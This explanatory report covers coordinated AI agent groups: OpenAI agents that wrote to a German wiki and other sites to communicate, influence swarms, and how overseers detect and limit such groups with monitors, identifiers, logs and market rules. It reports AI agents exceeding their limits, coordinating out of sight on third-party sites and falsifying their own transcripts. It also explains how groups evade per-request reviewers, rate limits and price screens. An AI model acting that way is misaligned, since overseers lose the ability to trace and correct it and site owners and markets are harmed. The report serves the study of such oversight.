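OpenAI has since confirmed that "our agents wrote to several internet sites", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the European Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki.

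The attribution is therefore firm for the episode as a whole, but less so for individual edits. The total is also uncertain, because the researchers counted over 3,700 user names while Lütje counted 3,103, and the wiki does not keep very short edits. The researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning, so they could not tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test.

The same researchers later found credible evidence of the agents on 23 sites, and Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI identified 18 that were not previously known, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*. The affected sites include a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher created in 2008 and link shorteners at two universities. Matching user names, timestamps, research questions and strings of data, and in some cases Azure addresses,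 are good evidence that the same group was involved. OpenAI has not said how many sites its agents used. The company says in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it is still notifying those affected.

#### What happened on Wikipedia's sites

The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes a much milder case. The foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests on practice pages that ordinary readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, possibly so that agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. The foundation found no sign that agents had used its systems to coordinate.

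The agents put more strain on the sites by reading them. They made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the query service for Wikidata, a database of facts. A group can therefore make a database unavailable to others without changing its records.

Wikipedia has many volunteers who watch recent changes, which may be why the agents did not settle there. They may also have found the German wiki first and had no reason to look further.

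#### Edit limits and review queues

Limiting how many edits each account could make would hardly have slowed the agents on the German wiki, who averaged fewer than five edits per user name over the whole episode. A combined limit on all new accounts would have worked better. On a wiki with two edits a year, a cap of 50 edits a day would not have affected honest users until the agents arrived. On a busy site, however, agents could use up the day's allowance within minutes and lock out every honest newcomer.

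A review queue hides new entries until a trusted person has approved them. German Wikipedia does this with edits by new contributors. This protects readers better, but reviewers still have to check every entry. Suppose they can check 100 entries a day and receive 400 from agents and 20 from honest newcomers. The queue grows by 320 entries a day and reaches 1,600 after five days. A newcomer who then corrects a date has to wait 16 days for the correction to appear.

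Wikipedia also requires its community's approval for automated editing, which OpenAI's agents did not have. In March 2026, its editors blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which had been editing for weeks, because it also lacked approval. According to Gizmodo, a post on the agent's blog accepted that the block was within the rules but described its edits as "cited and accurate". If they were, the rule deprived readers of some useful work. The rule also works only on bots that apply for approval or that somebody notices, so the Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to make their agents easy to identify.

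### Faking agreement

People often judge public opinion by how many voices they hear on each side of a debate. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

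Both sides of the net neutrality debate submitted fake comments. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million comments in the names of real people, most of whom had not consented. A 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality used automated software to send 7.7 million under invented names. Neither needed AI, but simple methods leave detectable patterns. For example, the data scientist Jeff Kao found over a million comments generated from one template by swapping synonyms.

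LLMs remove that trace. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health insurance programme. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. Weiss then withdrew them. In a separate test, people did no better than chance at telling such comments from human ones.

#### From single comments to lasting personas

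Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that the next step is a group of AI accounts that behave like a community. Each account would keep its own identity and memory, so it could spend months talking about football before it mentioned an election. The accounts would pursue a shared goal in different words and adjust to how people responded, with little human supervision. A reader would see the same opinion from several apparently unconnected people and might conclude that most people held it.

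This is a forecast that draws on existing research. The article reports no new experiment and no confirmed case of a swarm with all of these abilities. Experiments have tested some of the parts:

- **Coordination.** Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network in which some LLM accounts promoted a campaign. Telling these accounts who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss and vote on a strategy.
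- **Persuasion.** Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 LLM-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that the comments persuaded users several times as often as human ones. After users objected, the researchers did not publish it, so the result has not passed peer review.
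- **Changing a group's habits.** In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had LLM agents meet in pairs and earn a reward for choosing the same name for something. Once a group had settled on a name, a committed minority that always used a different one could get the rest to switch. The size of minority needed varied widely between models.

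None of these experiments tested whether a coordinated group changes what a real community believes. The Reddit accounts did not work together, and the other two experiments had no human participants.

Known campaigns have had little visible success so far. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that one operator had used its Claude model to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. OpenAI similarly said that a Russian campaign before Germany's 2025 election had limited reach, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT scams range from silly money-making ploys to calculated political meddling*. Companies can report only the campaigns they catch, and a swarm that built trust slowly would be among the hardest to catch.

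#### Moltbook

The number of accounts on a site can reveal little about how many people are behind them. Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then found the site's database unprotected and discovered that about 17,000 human accounts ran those agents, an average of 88 each.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected in the main part of the study, almost all of them on 5 February. Moltbook did not limit how often an account could post. These accounts usually commented within about 12 minutes of a new post, compared with more than two hours for others, so their comments would be among the first that readers saw. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds.

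Li concludes that a single person controlled all four accounts. The timing suggests a shared script, but the comments were more varied than usual, which Li acknowledges could mean there were several operators. One operator could also have produced that variety by giving the accounts different instructions.

Li also makes the wider claim that people were behind the site's most famous posts, such as those about agents founding a religion, but this is less certain. Li treats irregular posting times as a sign that a person was intervening, because the agents' software normally wakes them at regular intervals. Li uses a 44-hour shutdown to validate this method, but reports in one passage that the irregular accounts came back first and in another that the regular ones did. Wiz's count of human accounts does not depend on this method.

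#### Counting people instead of accounts

A site could reduce false agreement by limiting each person to one vote or comment. Asking the people named in the FCC comments to confirm them would have exposed much of the broadband campaign. It might not have stopped the student, who could have confirmed his fake comments from email addresses he controlled. Checking identity documents would be more effective, but it would exclude people who have none and deter anyone who fears an employer or a government.

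A public body can also ignore how many people submit an argument and consider only the argument itself, as US agencies are supposed to do with such comments. A million copies of one argument then carry no more weight than a single copy, but the drawback is that the body also ignores how many people signed a real petition.

### Flooding a channel

A group can make a communication channel useless without convincing anyone. According to The Decoder, a campaign with ties to China that OpenAI called "Uncle Spam" posted contradictory statements on subjects such as US trade policy. Such posts are unlikely to persuade anyone, but they can leave readers unable to tell what people really think.

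Flooding also works on private channels, where somebody has to read every message in case it matters. The developers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay for reports of security flaws. They ended the payments in January 2026 after receiving many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. This also hurt honest researchers who had earned money by finding real flaws. There is no sign that the senders of the false reports worked together, but a coordinated group could send far more.

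Charging for messages is another option. At one cent each, a million messages would cost $10,000, while someone who sent ten a day would pay about $3 a month. A refundable deposit would be cheaper for honest senders but would still exclude people without a bank card. Many systems instead put messages from known senders first. This doesn't burden established users, but newcomers' messages may go unread.

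### Putting pressure on one person

Some shared systems depend on a single volunteer. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2022 several accounts complained on its mailing list that he was working too slowly and urged him to share control. He gave joint control to a helpful contributor called Jia Tan, who in early 2024 released a version with a hidden way into other people's computers. An engineer discovered it within weeks because his logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Security researchers suspect that the accounts that complained were part of the same operation as Jia Tan, but nobody has proved it.

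That operation took more than two years and, as far as anyone knows, involved only people. AI agents could run many such operations at once and read each maintainer's past messages to find out what would work. Using many accounts also helps them avoid rules against harassment. If 40 accounts each send a volunteer five polite messages a day, the volunteer receives 200, but no single account appears abusive.

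Campaigns can also aim to silence someone. The Decoder describes another campaign with ties to China, "Sneer Review", which posted comments on TikTok and X to discredit critics such as the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. A target may still feel attacked by a hundred people even after learning that one operator runs all hundred accounts.

A project can require two people to approve any change in who controls it, so that wearing down one person is not enough, but small projects may not have a second person. Platforms can limit how many strangers may contact someone in a day, which would have cut the volunteer's 200 messages to a manageable number. However, the same limit could block a warning about a serious flaw, or complaints from many users who each noticed the same real problem.

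## How can a coordinated group be detected?

A group of accounts can overwhelm a volunteer with polite messages even if no single account breaks a rule. The same problem arises with orders on an exchange and edits to a database. An overseer has to work out which actions belong together, and then whether anything other than coordination could explain the pattern.

### What a check on single requests misses

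In *Your Agent Says Yes* (September 2026), Li and colleagues compared verdicts on single requests with the scheme those requests belonged to. They built a simulated crypto exchange for ten agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents were a "whale" (a wealthy trader) who started with $500,000, a promoter, a market maker, an insider, an arbitrageur, a short seller, a trader who tried to force indebted rivals to sell, and three retail traders who started with $10,000 each.

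The agents could send public and private messages and trade established coins at historical prices. They could also create tokens, whose prices depended on the agents' own trading. The whale's instructions were to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract retail buyers and plan an exit. The experiment therefore tests how a pump-and-dump scheme looks to an overseer, not whether agents would invent one.

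In four of the eight runs, another LLM reviewed every financial request before it reached the exchange. It could allow, flag or block a request, but flagged requests still went through. The reviewer saw the request, some of the agent's stored notes and up to five of that agent's earlier messages. It did not see what other agents had written, and it had no control over messages. The table shows what happened to one token, MOON, in one of these runs.

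| Round | What happened | Verdict on the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whale creates MOON and privately asks the promoter to build "community momentum" | Flagged |
| 2 | The promoter buys MOON, publicly predicts a three- to fivefold rise, and privately plans to sell in round 5 | Flagged |
| 2 | A retail trader buys MOON, citing the promoter | Allowed |
| 3 | The whale and the promoter try to sell, and both announce that they have sold | Both blocked |
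| 3 | The retail trader sells half its MOON after reading this | Flagged |
| 49–52 | The whale tries to sell four more times | All blocked |
| 53 | The whale tries again, and its MOON balance falls to zero | Flagged |

The reviewer was suspicious from the start and stopped six attempts to sell. But it judged each request separately, so the whale could keep trying until one got through. The reviewer also labelled the retail trader's sale a suspected pump-and-dump, although that trader was the scheme's target.

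The retail trader's cash fell by about $4,000 in the round when it bought and rose by about $4,100 in the round when it sold half. Li and colleagues do not claim that it lost money. The records show balances only at the end of each round, so they are not proof that the whale's last request emptied its account.

Across the four runs, the reviewer marked 2,878 of 5,435 requests as suspicious and blocked 503. It blocked 46% of the requests it labelled pump-and-dump, but only 11% of those it labelled coordinated manipulation and 4% of those it labelled wash trading. A large sale can look suspicious by itself, but coordination is visible only by comparing accounts. These percentages do not measure accuracy, because the same LLM chose both the label and the verdict.

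Reviewing individual requests may still have limited the whale's gains. When the established coins were rising, the whale's wealth grew by 5% and 9% in the two runs with a reviewer, compared with 28% and 65% in the two without. Two runs of each kind are too few to show that the reviewer caused the difference.

Li and colleagues conclude that an overseer needs to connect messages, requests and balances across all the agents and over time. To judge the promoter's prediction, for example, it would have to know that the promoter owned MOON, that the whale controlled most of the supply, and who had bought after reading the message. It should also remember blocked requests, so that it can judge the whale's sixth attempt to sell, in round 53, in light of the previous five. The researchers did not test such an overseer. They reconstructed the scheme themselves, after two of them read all 576 rounds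 of the experiment.

### Finding linked accounts

A real stock market produces too many records for anyone to read in this way. In 2017, FINRA, the private body that supervises US brokers, was processing an average of 37 billion orders, trades and other events a day, according to a then-current account by its chief executive, *Equity Market Surveillance Today and the Path Ahead* (Cook, 2017). Exchanges and regulators therefore use programs that search for signs that several accounts are linked.

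One sign is timing. Suppose two accounts each place 50 orders at random moments in a trading day of 23,400 seconds. They would place orders within a second of each other about

50 × 50 × 2/23,400 = 0.2 times a day.

If it happens 30 times in one day, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the two owners may simply subscribe to the same news service or use the same model.

Matched orders, with the same price and quantity on both sides, are harder to explain as innocent trading. When a group wash trades by passing tokens around a ring, each account ends up with as many tokens as it started with. A market maker also tries to end the day with little change in its holdings, but it trades with many unrelated customers. Investigators therefore look for accounts that trade heavily, mostly with one another, and whose holdings barely change.

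Accounts may also share a source of money or send their profits to the same place. Anyone can trace payments between wallets on a public blockchain, while in regulated markets an investigator usually has to ask brokers or banks. Common funding is good evidence of coordination if the source is a private wallet, but poor evidence if it is a large crypto exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. An operator can exploit this by funding every account through an exchange.

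#### Records that cover several exchanges

A group can place fake orders on one exchange and profit on another, so that neither exchange sees the whole scheme. In the second quarter of 2017, 54% of FINRA's cross-market alerts for shares pointed to possible manipulation by two or more participants acting together, though these were not proven cases. After FINRA began sending brokers reports on suspected layering, a form of spoofing that uses several fake orders, layering alerts fell by 82% in a year, according to Cook. Some brokers may not have known about the problem because only part of each scheme had passed through them.

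Linked products cause the same difficulty. A trader can push up a share's price to profit from options on that share, and FINRA's *Manipulative Trading* advises brokers to watch for this.

The consolidated audit trail gives US regulators a single record of orders in US-listed shares and options. The SEC ordered it in 2012, after the Flash Crash, and it became fully operational in 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the trail follows each order from the broker that receives it, through every exchange, until the order trades or the customer cancels it. Regulators need the record of cancellations to catch spoofers, and an older system they still use covers only completed trades.

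The audit trail also gives each customer an anonymous number that links the customer's orders across brokers and accounts. For individuals, brokers submit a scrambled version of the customer's tax number, and the system generates the customer number from it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Grants Further Relief From Including Personally Identifiable Information In CAT Reporting*. This makes one person with ten accounts easy to spot, but it doesn't link the accounts of an operator that uses ten people's names, because each name gets its own customer number.

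The record also does not cover futures, such as the E-minis that Sarao traded, or crypto tokens that trade outside the stock market. Its 2026 budget is about $156 million, nearly three times what the SEC estimated in 2016. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the record, though brokers would still report much the same information, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

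The European Union chose to connect its national regulators' data instead. According to Better Regulation's *Article 25a Mechanism to exchange order data* (2024), EU market abuse rules gave regulators until 5 June 2026 to set up a system for exchanging order data from trading venues with significant cross-border business, and until June 2028 to extend it to further types of instrument. In December 2025 the European Commission was still consulting on which venues to include, according to A&O Shearman's *EC proposes MAR amendments on market manipulation indicators* (2025).

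### Screening prices for cartels

Account surveillance works best when one operator controls the whole group. Competing sellers whose agents have learned to collude have different owners and bank accounts and never trade with one another, so an investigator may have only their prices as evidence.

Competition authorities use statistical tests called screens to decide which markets deserve a closer look. Idowu and colleagues list several signs that authorities screen for, including prices that bunch together, sudden lasting changes, and bidders who take turns winning.

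| Bids, in thousands of dollars | Average | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 96, 100, 104, 110 | 100 | 6.8% |
| 108, 109, 110, 111, 112 | 110 | 1.3% |

A screen for bunching would flag the second set of bids. Builders who bid independently usually make different estimates of the work, so their bids spread out. Members of a cartel may all bid just above the price of the firm they have chosen to win.

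Idowu and colleagues cite work in which machine-learning programs trained on past cartel cases reliably separated collusive tenders from competitive ones. In another study they cite, programs trained in one country also worked in others. But those cases involved people, and software that learned to collude without an agreement may leave different traces. There are few proven cases of such software to train detection programs on.

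#### Common shocks and shared models

A screen for sudden joint price increases also flags increases that occur because costs have risen for everyone. If asphalt makes up 30% of the cost of a road repair and its price rises by 20%, competitive bids should rise by about 6%. If bids rise by 15% instead, about nine percentage points remain to be explained. An investigator can allow for rising costs by comparing the bids with costs, or with bids in a similar region.

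Shared models are harder to allow for. Suppose the five builders start using the same AI model to estimate costs. They now make the same mistakes, so their bids bunch together even though each builder is still trying to win. The change is also sudden and lasting, which is the other sign of a cartel. In the study of German petrol stations, researchers used abrupt changes in pricing behaviour to identify which stations had adopted pricing software. A screen that treated every such change as a sign of collusion would have flagged stations simply for installing the software.

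Price levels help distinguish these cases. If bids bunch just above cost, the builders probably share an estimate and still compete. If they bunch far above cost, competition is weak, but investigators cannot tell from the bids alone whether anyone would punish a lower bid. Forced-deviation tests can be used to find out in a simulation, but investigators cannot rerun a real market.

A cartel that knows which screen an authority uses can also add random variation to its prices to avoid detection. Screening therefore cannot rule out collusion or prove it.

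### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose a platform tests 10,000 groups of accounts, of which 10 are manipulating it, and the test catches 90% of manipulating groups and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. It will flag 9 manipulating groups and about 100 innocent ones, so only 9 of about 109 flags will be correct.

| Method | Manipulating groups flagged | Innocent groups flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
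|---|---|---|---|
| The test above | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| A stricter test that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| The test above, then an unrelated test with the same error rates | 8 | 1 | 89% |

The 89% figure for two tests holds only if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose both tests rely on timing, and half of the 100 false alarms come from groups whose members use the same model. Both tests would probably flag those 50 groups, and only about 14% of the groups flagged by both would be correctly identified. Combining timing with something like funding is better, because firms that use the same model do not usually share a bank account.

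The result also depends on how common manipulation is, so most of the same software's flags can be correct on one exchange and false on another. If 1,000 of the 10,000 groups were manipulating the platform, as might be true of a poorly policed crypto exchange, the first test would produce 900 correct flags and 90 false ones.

In the original example, a platform that suspended every flagged group would punish about 100 innocent groups to stop nine guilty ones. A flag is a good reason to investigate a group, but penalties need stronger evidence.

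### Identifiers and activity logs for agents

Surveillance programs have to infer who is behind an account from what the account does. An agent identifier would supply some of that information directly. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a unique identifier for each instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy with its own user and history. Identifying only the model would not be enough, since unrelated people may be using thousands of copies of it.

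The identifier would come with information such as a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created the agent or that it created. The company that runs the agent for its user would normally issue the identifier and sign it cryptographically, so that others could check where it came from. Only that company would need to know the user's name.

Links between agents would expose a group. In an example from the same proposal, a user's agent creates several others, perhaps through different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records an identifier for each call. Police follow the links back to the original agent, and the company running it can identify the user. An exchange could likewise trace the agents behind twenty accounts that each place a fake order for 500 shares. If those agents all came from one parent, the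 exchange could treat the orders as a single order for 10,000.

Investigators need a record of what agents did, as well as identifiers that show which agents acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logs that record each agent's actions, the messages it passes to other agents, its intermediate results and changes in its state. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) adds the identities of the agents that contributed significantly to a task. With such logs, an overseer could have connected the whale's private request to the promoter's public prediction.

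The logs have to be stored where the agents cannot change them, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. Agents' written reasoning is not reliable evidence of whether they are colluding.

#### What identifiers miss

Identifiers can be stolen or lent. Someone who attached a stolen identifier to an agent could get an innocent person accused, so Chan and Kolt's group warns against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. A signature makes an identifier hard to forge but does not stop its owner from lending it.

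Other agents may have no identifier. A person who runs an open model on their own computer has no company to issue one. Chan and Kolt's group suggests that an automated service could issue identifiers, much as one issues free security certificates to websites. Sites could also limit what unidentified agents may do, though this fails if the agent passes for a human. Even a registered operator could break the link between two agents by copying one agent's inputs into a new one by hand.

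Whoever issues identifiers must also check the information behind them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites TRUSTe, a company from the early web, as a warning. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Better identity checks would not detect collusion that independent operators' agents learn. If two rival shops' pricing agents keep prices high, each agent has a genuine identifier that leads to a different owner. The identifiers might reveal that the shops use the same model, which would help an investigator interpret a price screen, but they would not show whether either agent punishes price cuts.

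### The privacy objection

A record that links everything an assistant does over several months might reveal what its user buys, reads and asks about. Thieves could steal this record, governments could demand it, and companies could use it to rank customers. People who report wrongdoing may depend on nobody being able to connect their accounts.

Supporters of identifiers reply that identification need not be public. Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and disclose it only when needed, such as for legal action. Internet providers already do this when they identify customers to criminal investigators. Sites could also require identifiers only for high-stakes actions such as large payments.

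A log can also reveal less by storing a document's hash, a short code computed from its contents, instead of the document itself. An investigator who later obtains the document can compute the code again and check that it matches. This protects long documents better than simple entries. If an entry contains only a share's name and an order size, someone who stole the log could compute the codes for every likely combination and find the one that matches.

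The US audit trail originally collected customers' names, addresses and years of birth. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring these for individuals in the United States, because hackers could use them to impersonate customers. The SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) said the system could still generate reliable customer numbers without them. A further change in January 2026 extended the exemption to companies and foreign customers. Regulators who want a customer's name must now ask the broker.

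SEC Commissioner Crenshaw objected to the 2025 decision in *Declawing The CAT*, comparing it to wiping "the fingerprints from the scene of the crime" and asking whether fraud would become harder to spot. It probably won't for a single customer with many accounts, because the customer number links the accounts and the broker can supply the name later. Her concern is stronger for a group. If ten people at one address open accounts for the same operator, the audit trail lists them as ten separate customers and no longer contains the address that would have connected them. A regulator can still request the address from their brokers, but only after something else has made the accounts look suspicious.

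## Which market rules would limit a coordinated group?

Many market rules apply to every trader, so they can limit a coordinated group before anyone has found out which traders are acting together. An investigation can take months, which is too slow to stop a crash that can be over in minutes. Some of these rules cap the damage a group can do, some make coordination harder, and some take away the profit. All of them also burden honest traders, and a group can get around several of them more easily than a single trader could.

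Few of these rules are new. Idowu and colleagues reviewed the sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance tools that authorities use against human cartels, and proposed an AI version of each. Researchers have tested only some of these proposals on AI agents.

### Stopping the whole market

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops the stock market for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes it for the day. The pause gives people time to check the news and buyers time to arrive, as the five-second pause did in the 2010 Flash Crash. But if the sellers share a model and the news hasn't changed, they will probably try to sell again as soon as trading resumes.

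The main objection is that the prospect of a halt can speed up selling. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot sell during a halt, so they have a reason to sell just before one. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared model markets with and without a circuit breaker. With a breaker, volatility rose sharply as the price approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the market data in the paper supported the model's predictions. The breaker also lowered prices in general, according to a summary by the MIT Sloan School of Management.

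In January 2016, new rules in China paused trading for 15 minutes after the market moved 5% and closed it for the day after 7%. On both 4 and 7 January the market fell 5%, reopened, and was down 7% within minutes. Regulators then suspended the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility and speculation. Halts can also interact with price limits on individual shares. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, in a small group of shares, prices were drawn towards those limits as much as six times more strongly when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

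China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which probably made the problem worse. US circuit breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020, but never twice on the same day. This suggests that widely spaced thresholds avoid the worst of the magnet effect, though it does not prove that the halts helped. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts by volatility instead of price, which weakened the effect in its model.

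A group can also trigger a halt on purpose. Suppose trading in a share pauses after a 5% fall, and the price is already down 4.5%. Several accounts selling together need to push it down only half a percentage point more. The group could profit if it had used a linked product that still trades elsewhere to bet on a fall, or if the pause stopped a rival from selling.

### Limits on prices and positions

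Price bands block trades too far from recent prices. For shares in large US companies, the band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds. Such a band would have blocked the one-cent trades of the Flash Crash. But on 24 August 2015 the bands caused almost 1,300 pauses, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders could not correct a fund's price while it was paused. A group can also avoid the bands by moving a price slowly, because the bands move with the price.

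Some traders profit from daily price limits. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (2019) found that large investors on China's Shenzhen exchange tended to buy shares on the day the price hit its 10% upper limit and sell them the next day.

A position limit caps how much one trader may hold. In the earlier example of a bubble, two AI traders made $1,350 by buying 750 shares each and selling them after trend followers had pushed up the price. Suppose the limit is 400 shares per trader.

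| | Limit of 400 shares each | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the two traders buy | 800 | 1,500 |
| Price after trend followers buy | $11.28 | $12.40 |
| Profit from selling everything to them | $384 | $1,350 |

With the limit, the traders would make $480 by keeping their shares, so selling everything to the trend followers no longer pays. But an operator with four accounts could recreate the original bubble by buying 375 shares through each. The limit works only if the exchange adds up the holdings of accounts under common control, which agent identifiers could make easier. It does little about a herd, because a hundred separate funds may all be within their limits.

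### Kill switches

A kill switch stops one firm's trading. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. EU rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. This works well for a malfunction but poorly for deliberate manipulation if only the manipulator can use the switch, so an exchange or broker needs one as well. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, and an operator can continue trading through another broker.

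The Bank of England is considering broader limits. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. By late September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

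Breeden did not specify how the switch would work. A switch that stopped everyone from trading would be a circuit breaker, except that someone would have to decide within seconds that AI models were at fault. When models herd, each one may be working properly but giving the same answer as the others.

A switch that stops only AI agents would need a reliable label on every order showing whether an AI agent placed it. It could also make a crash worse. During the 2010 flash crash, many firms' programs stopped trading at once, which left some shares with no realistic offers to buy. If AI agents come to supply much of a market's liquidity, stopping them all would have the same effect. A narrower switch could block their orders to sell at whatever price is available but leave their offers to buy in place.

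Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into agents' goals. An agent might, for example, avoid selling heavily into a falling market. If only one firm adopted this goal, it would sell later than its rivals and at lower prices, so the rule would have to apply to every firm.

### Charging for cancelled orders

A spoofer needs to place large orders and cancel them, so an exchange can make cancelling expensive. The spoofer in the earlier example gained $20 by cancelling fake orders for 10,000 shares. A charge of 0.3 cents per cancelled share would cost her $30.

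The same charge could drive away honest market makers. Suppose a market maker places 100 orders of 100 shares each, cancels 95 of them as prices change, and earns one cent a share on the other five. It makes $5 and pays $28.50 in charges. When Italy's stock exchange introduced a fee in 2012 for traders who placed many orders per completed trade, the number of shares on offer in its order book fell, according to Friederich and Payne's *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity* (2015).

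An exchange can spare most market makers by charging only accounts with an unusually high number of orders per trade. But a group can spread its fake orders over twenty accounts so that none stands out. It can also trade with itself to lower each account's number of orders per trade. The charge doesn't limit cartels or herds, because their orders are genuine.

### Replacing continuous trading with short auctions

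On most exchanges, an order can trade the instant it arrives. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges should instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at one price. Being slightly faster than other traders would then bring little advantage.

Short auctions would also make spoofing harder. If nobody can see the orders until the auction ends, a fake order misleads no one, and whoever placed it risks having it filled. But many existing auctions publish a provisional price, which a group can move by placing orders and withdrawing them at the last moment. An exchange can prevent this by banning late cancellations or ending the auction at a random time.

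Auctions have a more limited effect on cartels. Idowu and colleagues cite the argument that sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without being noticed immediately. But if the next auction is a second later and the exchange publishes the results, the others can respond then. When agents act as a herd, an auction slows the resale of the same contracts between fast traders but does not create new buyers.

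An auction's pricing rule can affect collusion more than its timing does. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bid, while in a second-price auction they pay the next-highest bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that switching from first-price to second-price disrupted collusion between learning programs in advertising auctions, according to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026).

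### Hiding or delaying prices

Sellers cannot punish a price cut until they notice it. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices charged by individual concrete producers, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year, according to a 1997 paper by Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard. The European Commission, by contrast, got container shipping companies to stop announcing price increases they were not committed to making, according to Idowu and colleagues.

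The formula for cartels shows how much a delay might help. Suppose rivals learn of a breach after k periods instead of one. The cheater then earns the higher profit D for k periods, and cooperation pays only if

δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

For the two traders in the Kyle market, the right-hand side is 0.53. Learning agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would stop cooperating if the delay were 13 periods or more. But researchers chose that discount factor for their simulations, and a firm that values profit a year from now only 10% less than profit today would keep cooperating unless the delay were about six years. A short delay therefore disrupts agents programmed to be impatient but doesn't stop patient firms that understand their market.

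Hiding information can even backfire when programs learn without communicating. Sivachandran and Paleja report that Calvano and colleagues found pricing programs colluded only modestly less when they could not observe rivals' actions accurately. The trading programs of Dou and colleagues also kept their profits high when they could not monitor one another, because bad luck had led them to avoid large orders.

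Buyers need current prices too. Germany's public database of petrol prices helps drivers find the cheapest station, which it couldn't do if prices were published a day late. A shop could show current prices only to its customers, but a rival's agent can pose as a customer.

### Steering buyers to sellers that cut prices

An online platform can reward price cuts by showing the cheapest seller first. Suppose two sellers share a market equally and the platform starts showing only the cheaper one. A seller that cuts its price by a cent roughly doubles its profit, so D is 2C. But punishment also becomes harsher, because competition for a single place pushes N to about zero. The formula gives (2C − C)/2C = 0.5, so patient sellers can still collude.

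Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest examined a stronger rule in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023). Under this rule, a seller that cuts its price also gets an advantage in later periods, so a rival cannot regain the top place just by matching the cut. If the seller kept the top place for 14 periods, sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could no longer sustain the cartel. In simulations with Q-learning programs, the researchers found that platforms may need such rules, which depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally, to have much effect.

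Sellers can respond by moving part of the price into delivery charges or by reducing quality. The rule also fails if one operator runs all the leading sellers, since that operator gains nothing by undercutting itself. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may not want lower prices. Steering customers too strongly could also lead sellers to bankrupt one another, as many of the LLM sellers in *Agent Bazaar* did when customers could compare them easily.

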